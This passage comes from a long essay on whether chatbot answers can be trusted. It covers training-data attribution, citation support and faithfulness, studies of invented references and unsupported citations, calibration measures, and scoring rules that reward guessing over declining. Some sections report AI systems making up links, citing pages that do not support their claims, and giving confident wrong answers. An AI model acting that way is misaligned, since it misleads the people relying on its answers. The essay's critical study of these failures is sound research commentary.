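Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to testing this by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it with multiple-choice questions about facts linking two things, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. Of the roughly 660 facts the first model got right, the second got only 261 wrong. It may have got some of the others right because the filter missed a sentence or the right option was easy to guess, but many of these facts evidently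 didn't depend on any one sentence that stated them.

For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed text, the researchers checked whether influence functions could find that text. With one standard method, only 19% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both things in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. The best method they tried reached 26%. The models were very small, and larger ones may rely more on sentences that state the fact, as Chang and colleagues suggest. But better calculations are unlikely to find such sentences every time, since a model can give a true answer without relying much on any document that contains it.

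### Closed, synthetic and very large collections

The visitor can't use any of these methods on her chatbot, because the companies behind leading models generally keep their training text private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training", as Huang and colleagues note, but a summary won't show whether the text included a particular parish register. A company could trace answers for its users, but they would have to trust its choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method best suits their claim.

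Storage is another barrier. TrackStar's index took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, so OLMo's training text would need about 2,500 terabytes if storage grew in proportion. Checking the estimates is harder still, because it means training many models on different parts of the text. *STRIDE* (2026) reports such checks for models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, a size at which some competing methods were already too slow to finish.

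Developers also train on text written by other models. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) distinguishes "two histories" of this synthetic data, which are how each item was generated and how it then affected the model. If the date came from a synthetic essay on Victorian ports, even a perfect search would lead the visitor to another unsourced claim. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested a method for identifying which model had written passages about financial risk. The method was right 98.7% of the time on the original text, but only 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. It could still distinguish nearly all of the generated text from the human writing it was compared with, so the visitor might learn that a machine wrote the essay but not which one.

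### What a recovered source would justify

Even if these barriers disappeared and a reliable tool traced the chatbot's answer to the 1891 local history, the visitor would know why the chatbot says 3 May 1824, but not whether that date is correct. The tool would give the same explanation if the historian had misread the register and the man was born on 8 May. An accurate document can also lead a model to a wrong answer. When Chang and colleagues asked their model which country Victoria Park is in, meaning one in Australia, it said the United Kingdom. The passage that most influenced this answer accurately gave the location of a different Victoria Park, in London.

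The date is now only as believable as the book, and she can ask what a historian would ask about it, such as who wrote it and whether he had seen the register. If the answers are good, the book gives her a reason to believe the date. The chatbot has only helped her find the book, much as Hinchman's speaker sends a doubtful listener to Diogenes Laertius.

Recovering a source can more easily remove a reason to believe an answer than supply one. If the date turned out to rest on a novel, or on pages about other harbour officials, she would have a reason not to rely on it, though it could still be right. For the breakfast, the tool might return menus and memoirs of the period, which would show that the answer was a guess. She should draw this conclusion cautiously, because today's methods often miss documents that matter.

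A keyword search and an influence estimate could also give her different results. BM25 might find a transcript of the register that confirms 3 May, while the influence estimate suggests that the chatbot guessed the date from other men's birthdays. She should then believe the date because of the transcript, but trust the chatbot no more than before. If the transcript had instead strongly influenced the answer, the chatbot would be more like Millar's fuel gauge, since a different date in the register would probably have produced a different answer. That would add little to her confidence in this date, which the transcript already confirms, but it would give her some reason to trust the chatbot about other people in the same register.

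## Does a citation supply the missing warrant?

Suppose the visitor asks a chatbot that can search the web, and it gives the deputy harbour master's date of birth with a link to a transcript of the parish register. She still doesn't know which training documents shaped the model, but she no longer needs to, because she can read the entry and find out who transcribed it.

A good citation lets the reader judge a source instead of relying on the AI's word. The warrant then comes from the transcript, and the link only saves the visitor the trouble of finding it. If the link is dead or leads to the register of a different parish, she is no better off than she was without it.

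*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, warns that a list of sources can "simulate traceability". It suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The last question is easy to forget. A tourist leaflet that gives the date as 3 May 1824 would be adequate for a pub quiz but not for a plaque. The town council's website wouldn't be adequate for the plaque either if the council got the date from a chatbot.

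### How the reference gets there

A model that answers from its weights can only recall references, but a system that retrieves documents can look them up. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a design in which each retrieved document has a code and the model writes only that code after a sentence. Ordinary software then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the full reference. The model cannot invent a document this way because it never writes an author's name or a title. But it can still put a real document's code after a sentence that misrepresents the document.

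Other systems attach citations after writing the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call these citations unfaithful by design, since they don't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. Even a system that searches first can do this. The model reads one set of documents and writes its answer, and then a separate search finds the documents that the reader sees.

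### References to nothing

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses that AI systems cite actually work. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and later disappeared. If not, they counted the address as invented, although the archive may have missed some real pages. By this measure, ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invented 3% to 13% of their links.

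The "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches many times and writes a long report, had the highest rate. The archive had no copy of any of the dead links from four of OpenAI's models, which suggests that these models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

These systems are old, and the fault is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking their links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and ended below 1% for the other two. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, did less well because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

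Models that can't search do much worse. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave valid URLs only 40% to 70% of the time, while a version of GPT-4 with a search engine didn't invent any.

Even a genuine recalled reference may not show that the model learned anything from the work itself. In *What has ChatGPT read?*, Spennemann (2023) found that every genuine archaeological reference ChatGPT gave him was also cited on Wikipedia. In 2025 he found the same for ChatGPT-4o, ScholarGPT and DeepSeek R1. He infers that Wikipedia supplied at least some of the information. Well-known works tend to appear in many other bibliographies too, which weakens that inference. Still, a model can learn a title from anyone who cites it. If the chatbot names the 1891 history of the port, it may have got the name from a footnote and the date from somewhere else.

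Invented references have done their most visible damage in court. In an early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers over opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of such cases, had recorded several hundred by late 2025. Court opinions are among the easiest references to check, since any lawyer can look one up, and the other side has a strong reason to do so, whereas nobody is paid to catch the visitor's mistakes. This helps explain why so many of the inventions in court filings have come to light.

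### Real pages that don't support the claim

Invented links are becoming rarer, but citations to real pages that don't contain the claim remain a bigger problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports on 130 questions. They fetched every page the models cited and had another model judge whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

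All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 94% led to a page on the right subject, but the sources supported only 48% of its cited claims. Among the leading models, the share of supported claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Several newer models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to today's best systems. They do show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

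Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. They also assumed a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. If the chatbot wrote three sentences about the port and cited the register only after the last one, the register would have to support all three.

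Onweller and colleagues also raised the limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models had too much material to keep track of. Longer searches may also produce reports in which more sentences share a citation, which would exaggerate the fall. Even so, a long list of sources isn't a reason to trust a report more.

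Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where such systems go wrong. They studied three open research systems. In each, one AI agent searches and summarises pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. They compared sentences from each stage with what the agent at that stage had received.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in between 1% and 15% of their sentences. When an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q summarised everything it had found for a query at once, the rate was 62%. Of the mistakes in AI-Q's final reports, 85% arose at the orchestrator, but only about a third of those were claims with no basis in its material. In the rest, the material supported the claim but the orchestrator lost the citation, cited only some of the sources it needed, or relied on notes that had no citation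 to begin with. (The researchers used an AI judge here too, and it chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.)

An uncited sentence of this kind resembles a mursal report, in which a narrator left out his source. The sentence may well be true, but the reader can't tell it from one the orchestrator made up.

People have audited citations too. One audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the EBU, the alliance of Europe's public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in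 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

Broadcasters have an interest in showing that AI companies mishandle their journalism, though they are also well placed to notice when it happens. The audit is more than a year old. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures when the EBU called for tighter rules on AI in July 2026.

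The largest medical study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 medical questions. It used a program called SourceCheckup to split each answer into separate statements and compare each statement with the sources cited for it, covering 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors independently assessed some of the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and sources sometimes contradicted the answers that cited them. For GPT-4o with web search, one of the better systems at the time, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

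Those last two figures are consistent only if the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with two statements would be fully supported 49% of the time, and one with five only 17% of the time. Medical answers usually contain more than two statements, yet slightly over half of GPT-4o's were fully supported. A reader who opens one link and doesn't find the claim there should therefore be more suspicious of the other citations in the same answer.

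### Whether the model used the page

Citation support is whether the cited document backs the sentence. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on that document in producing the sentence. (The formal definition that Wallat and colleagues give of a faithful citation also requires support, but it is clearer to keep the two apart.)

Support and faithfulness can occur separately. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) imagine a medical system that recalls from its training how two drugs interact, then attaches a document that happens to agree. The document supports the answer, but the citation isn't faithful because the answer didn't come from the document. Now suppose the chatbot reads a transcript that says the deputy harbour master was baptised on 3 May 1824, writes that he was born on that date, and cites the transcript. This citation is faithful because the model took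 the date from the transcript, but the transcript doesn't support the claim.

Faithfulness is harder to test than support, because the same words and link can appear whether or not the model used the document. Wallat and colleagues looked for signs that a model was matching words instead of using the document. They gave real questions, along with five passages from Wikipedia, to Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to cite its sources. When the model cited a passage for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", they added just that phrase to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The added words don't make that document a better source, so the model should not start citing it.

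When the model repeated its earlier statement, it often cited the altered document. It did so 57% of the time if the document was relevant but had gone uncited before, and 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random. The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is misleading because 57% is how often the model cited the altered document in this test, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also covers only one model, from 2024. It does show that the right words in a document can be enough for the model to cite it.

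Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see how this might happen. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each one twice, once with a document that gave the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied small parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

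Copying the model's activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break its tendency to cite, even though the word was the same in both runs. This was apparently because the activity reflected whether the same name had appeared in the document. The activity at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that a shallow process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, can determine whether a model cites.

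The model is small, and matching names is a good way to find the right source when each document is a single sentence, as these were. The experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the document when it answered. But matching names would fail for two men with the same surname, and a port quite likely had a father and son in the same trade.

If the visitor opens the transcript and finds the date of birth there, she needn't care whether the chatbot used it, because the transcript is just as good either way. Faithfulness matters more when a reader can't judge the document herself. A patient who can't follow a clinical trial may rely on the model to have read it properly, and her reliance is misplaced if the model never used the trial.

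It also matters because a search for agreement tends to find agreement. Say the chatbot is right about half of such dates. If a date is right, a later search finds a page that agrees 90% of the time. If it is wrong, the search still finds one 30% of the time, because somebody else made the same slip. (These are invented figures.) Finding a page then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.3}=3,$$

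which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. That is some evidence, but less than a neat link after the date suggests. Worse, if the search looks only for pages that give 3 May, the visitor will never see the register entry that gives 8 May. A system that reads the documents before it answers can at least notice that they disagree.

### What readers do with citations

Readers tend to trust an answer more when it has citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations and others saw one or five. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over them. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search on the finished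 answer, so even the "valid" citations were attached afterwards. The others who saw citations got addresses left over from other people's questions.

Citations raised the average rating by 0.39 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones, which implies that random citations raised the rating by only about 0.12 points.

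Citations probably raise trust a little, but the evidence that random ones do is weak. Ding and colleagues say that trust rose significantly even when the citations were random, but the direct comparison they describe doesn't show this. It includes answers with citations only if people had checked them. Those with random citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance.

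The gap between random and valid citations is a little odd, because the two looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, and people did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers. One possible explanation is that people who caught one absurd address trusted the later answers less. About 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once, though checking showed them only the address and not what was on the page.

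Surveys suggest that people open more links than this, though they rely on what people say about themselves. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. Among people who use chatbots for news, the figure for always or often was 42%, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. It ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. (A much lower figure of 4%, which The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives for the same habit, is a share of everyone in the survey, and most of them don't get news from chatbots at all.)

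Opening every link takes up much of the time that using AI saves, which helps explain why people leave links unopened. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey in nine countries in which 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from it. Yet 75% of those who used AI for factual questions said they trusted the answers.

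Professionals may check more. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said that checking a model's references reassured them about its answers. One used Perplexity because it shows its sources. A doctor can recognise a good medical journal at a glance and so judge whether the source is adequate, but she has to read the article to learn whether it supports the claim.

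An unopened citation is still worth something. Let $s$ be the share of cited sentences that their sources support, $r$ the chance that a supporting source is right, and $u$ the chance that an unsupported sentence is true anyway. The chance that a cited sentence is true is then

$$sr+(1-s)u.$$

If $r=0.95$ and $u=0.5$, which are only guesses, the result is 72% with GPT-5.4's 48% for $s$ and 85% with Claude Opus 4.5's 77%. The citation helps most when the reader opens the link, because the figure then rises to 95% if she finds the claim there and falls to 50% if she doesn't.

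Many people see the same footnote in a printed book or a Wikipedia article, and one of them may notice that it is wrong and correct it. A chatbot usually writes each answer for one person, so if that person doesn't open the cited link, probably nobody will.

### Claims that carry their own check

Some claims can be checked directly, without a citation or an honest speaker. The number that would refute the Collatz conjecture was one example, and a mathematical proof in Lean is another. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

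Someone still has to make sure that the theorem Lean checked is the one described in English. If the announcement claims a result for all whole numbers, a proof for only the even ones may be correct, but it doesn't establish the claim. And a person who hears that Lean accepted a proof, but doesn't run the program herself, is relying on testimony again, though many others can repeat the check.

A claim about the past occasionally works in much the same way. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method of protecting data, depend on "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied these without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to give itself a secret way in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had taken less than half an hour to work out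 where the seeds came from. An ordinary random number generator, started from a computer's clock, had produced them.

This answer needed no provenance, because other people could run the generator and compare its output with the published seeds. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. The seeds are 160 bits long, so a wrong recipe has only one chance in $2^{160}$ of producing a particular seed by accident. Even someone who tried $2^{40}$ wrong recipes, about a trillion, would have a chance of roughly

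$$\frac{2^{40}}{2^{160}}=2^{-120}$$

of hitting it.

Earlier searchers had followed a lead with much better provenance. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying phrases. The recollection came from the right place, but it was wrong. The model's account came from an untraceable mixture of training and calculation, and it was right in a way that anyone with a computer could confirm. (The calculation doesn't reveal what anybody at the agency was thinking, but a backdoor is much less plausible if the numbers came from a clock.)

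Most facts can't be checked the way a seed can. A seed is long, exact and public, and a proposed origin either produces it or doesn't. Nothing about "3 May 1824" makes it a more likely date of birth than "4 May 1824", and no calculation from the present state of the world will produce one and not the other. The visitor could check some claims by measurement, such as the length of the harbour wall if the chatbot gave her one. But the birth happened about two centuries ago, and she can learn about it only from what somebody wrote down. To check the date, she has to find another source and then ask where that source got it.

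A citation does, however, turn part of the problem into something she can check. She can't observe whether the man was born on 3 May, but she can find out in a minute whether the transcript gives that date, without trusting the chatbot at all. She then has to decide whether to trust the transcriber and the curate.

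## Does calibrated confidence supply the missing warrant?

Suppose the chatbot can't give a link but says it is 80% sure that the deputy harbour master was born on 3 May 1824. If such dates are right eight times in ten when it says 80%, the visitor seems to know how far to believe this one. She might then feel she doesn't need the register, the curate or the local historian.

### Calibration and resolution

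A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its statements that are true. Among the statements it makes with confidence $c$, a share $c$ are true:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c\quad\text{for every }c.$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of calibration from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who applied it to weather forecasts in 1982. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other figure she gives.

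To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in a bin and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% and gets 48 right, and gives 40 at 60% and gets 24 right, its error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researchers choose.

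A source can have no calibration error at all and still be of little use. One that says 70% about everything, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the hearer no help in deciding which answers to doubt. It lacks resolution, which is how well stated confidence separates true statements from false ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, takes account of both. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is true and 0 when it is false, then

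$$\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

The right-hand side groups the answers by stated confidence. Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers at confidence $p_k$, of which a share $\bar y_k$ are true, and $\bar y$ is the share of all answers that are true. The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures resolution, which improves the score by lowering it. The third depends only on how often the source is right. The source that always says 70% scores 0 − 0 + 0.21. A source that was right just as often, but said 100% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong, would score 0 − 0.21 + 0.21, or zero.

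Now take a source that always says 80%. It is right 90% of the time on the common three-quarters of questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But the birthday of a minor Victorian official is one of the rarer questions, so the visitor hears 80% about an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right. If the source said 90% and 50% where each was appropriate, its resolution would rise from 0 to

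$$0.75(0.9-0.8)^2+0.25(0.5-0.8)^2=0.03,$$

and its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to 0.13. That is a small change in the average, although for her it is the difference between a fairly safe answer and a coin toss.

### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to find a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one. Reading token probabilities works less well for a date, because "3 May" and "May 3rd" are the same answer but split the probability between them. For short-answer trivia questions, they instead showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two replies.

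Ordinary users usually can't see these probabilities. They can ask the question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, though this misses errors the model repeats every time. Or they can ask the model for a percentage.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the percentage is only more generated text. A model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. This is a good reason not to take the number at face value, but the number may still be informative, because later training can tie it more closely to the facts, and tests can show whether it has.

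The first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text, tends to produce good calibration without anyone aiming for it. Kalai and colleagues explain that if the probabilities a model gave to its likelier texts were systematically too high, lowering them would improve its predictions, so training would normally lower them. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that graders mark as correct, so this correction no longer applies in the same way. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

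Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traced the change through four small open models whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. Training on preferred answers raised the models' confidence by about 9 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. But when Moon rescaled each copy's probabilities with a single adjustable number, copies from before and after this training were about equally well calibrated. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Someone with a set of questions and known answers could therefore largely undo the shift in these models' confidence, but a reader with only the chatbot's reply could not.

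### Birthdays that appear once

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls birthdays arbitrary facts because nobody can work one out from a pattern in the others. A model that has never seen a particular birthday can only guess. The paper estimates how often this will happen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

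Kalai and Santosh Vempala made an early version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version covers models that can answer "I don't know", and its bound on the error rate, $\text{err}$, amounts to

$$\text{err}+\delta\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training statements whose subject appears only once, and $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The term $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million statements, the two fractions subtract about two percentage points, so a calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong if $s$ were 20%. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. With real text, the error rate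 would probably be higher.

The theorem allows a model to be right about facts it saw only once. A model with a perfect memory would get the deputy harbour master's birthday right even if only one local history gave it. Its unavoidable errors would concern officials whose birthdays appear nowhere in the text, and the facts seen once only indicate how often such people are likely to come up.

Calibration doesn't prevent these errors, and in a sense it explains them. When a person's birthday is missing from its training data, a calibrated model gives each day a probability of about 1/365, and each day is correct about that often. But the program then picks one day and prints it without the probability. People wouldn't much like seeing the probability either. Kalai and colleagues give "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of an unnatural thing to say.

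A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never make anything up if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, therefore says that made-up answers are not inevitable, though accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

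### Marks for not knowing

Later training could teach models to decline when they don't know, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who uses such scores to choose between two otherwise identical models will choose the one that guesses.

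Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the probability of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, which looks like a slip.) If the chatbot has a 50% chance of being right about the harbour master, answering under a threshold of 0.75 would earn it 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so it should decline. They want to put this rule into the main tests that developers compete on, because good results on a separate test for made-up answers would count for little beside them.

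They acknowledge that the rule treats all mistakes alike, so a birth date wrong by a day is penalized as heavily as one wrong by forty years. They also acknowledge that it fits single questions better than a biography containing fifty claims, some right and some wrong.

Moon raises a more serious difficulty, that a model may decline more often without using the threshold. He tested the four small models at three stages of training each. Without further instructions, they declined 20% of questions on average at a threshold of 0.75. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen or stayed the same. Even when he told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, the threshold hardly affected whether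 they gave it.

More powerful models do better at this, though still not well. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in 2026 and found that they declined more often as the threshold rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. The proposal is meant to change what developers train models to do, so these results don't refute it. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to follow two thresholds, but it failed to apply others consistently. At 0.75 it answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when he also asked it to keep the reply to a few words. The same method worked better on a model from another family, so the failure may have more to do with the first model than with training in general.

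### Results from 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores them on factual questions with an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. When the company introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In late 2026 the company listed scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

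That is a large improvement in one year. But Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and if the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it must have got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about two times in three. On an index of this kind, a wrong answer also loses as many points as a right one gains, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is too low a standard for a plaque.

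A model that knows little can also avoid making things up. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate (1%) in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis list, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated percentages directly. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, did much worse. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person isn't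 much of a standard.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had said 82.7% about every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.04 lower, so its resolution must have been at least 0.04. In other words, the percentages did carry information about which answers were right, even though they were generated text.

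Fifty of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The models generally gave 25% for these, treating their answers as guesses, though they were right rather more often than that. A model should treat the question about the harbour master's breakfast the same way. But the test required a percentage and offered four options, which made 25% the obvious figure for a guess, while the visitor's question offers no options and doesn't require a percentage.

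### What readers infer from the wording

Most answers come without a percentage, so readers have to judge a model's confidence from its prose. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

The researchers measured resolution by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

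$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}I(C_i>C_j),$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence in right answer $i$, $C_j$ the confidence in wrong answer $j$, and $I$ is 1 if the first is higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60. So the models' probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it was lost when the models explained themselves in ordinary prose.

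Readers also overestimated the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately chose a mix of easy and hard questions, which meant the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to more accurate answers might reasonably have expected better.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. People responded sensibly to the expressions of doubt, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. If the chatbot adds a paragraph about the curate, the font and the spring weather of 1824, the visitor should be no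 more confident about the date unless she can check some of it.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated models whose wording matched their internal probabilities by counting only the cases where the two happened to agree. Readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling which answers were right. But when they answered the questions themselves, they were no more accurate than before. They didn't know enough to correct the models even when they had reason to doubt them. The visitor would be in the same position with a date marked "somewhat sure", except that she could check the register.

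### Can a probability replace a reason?

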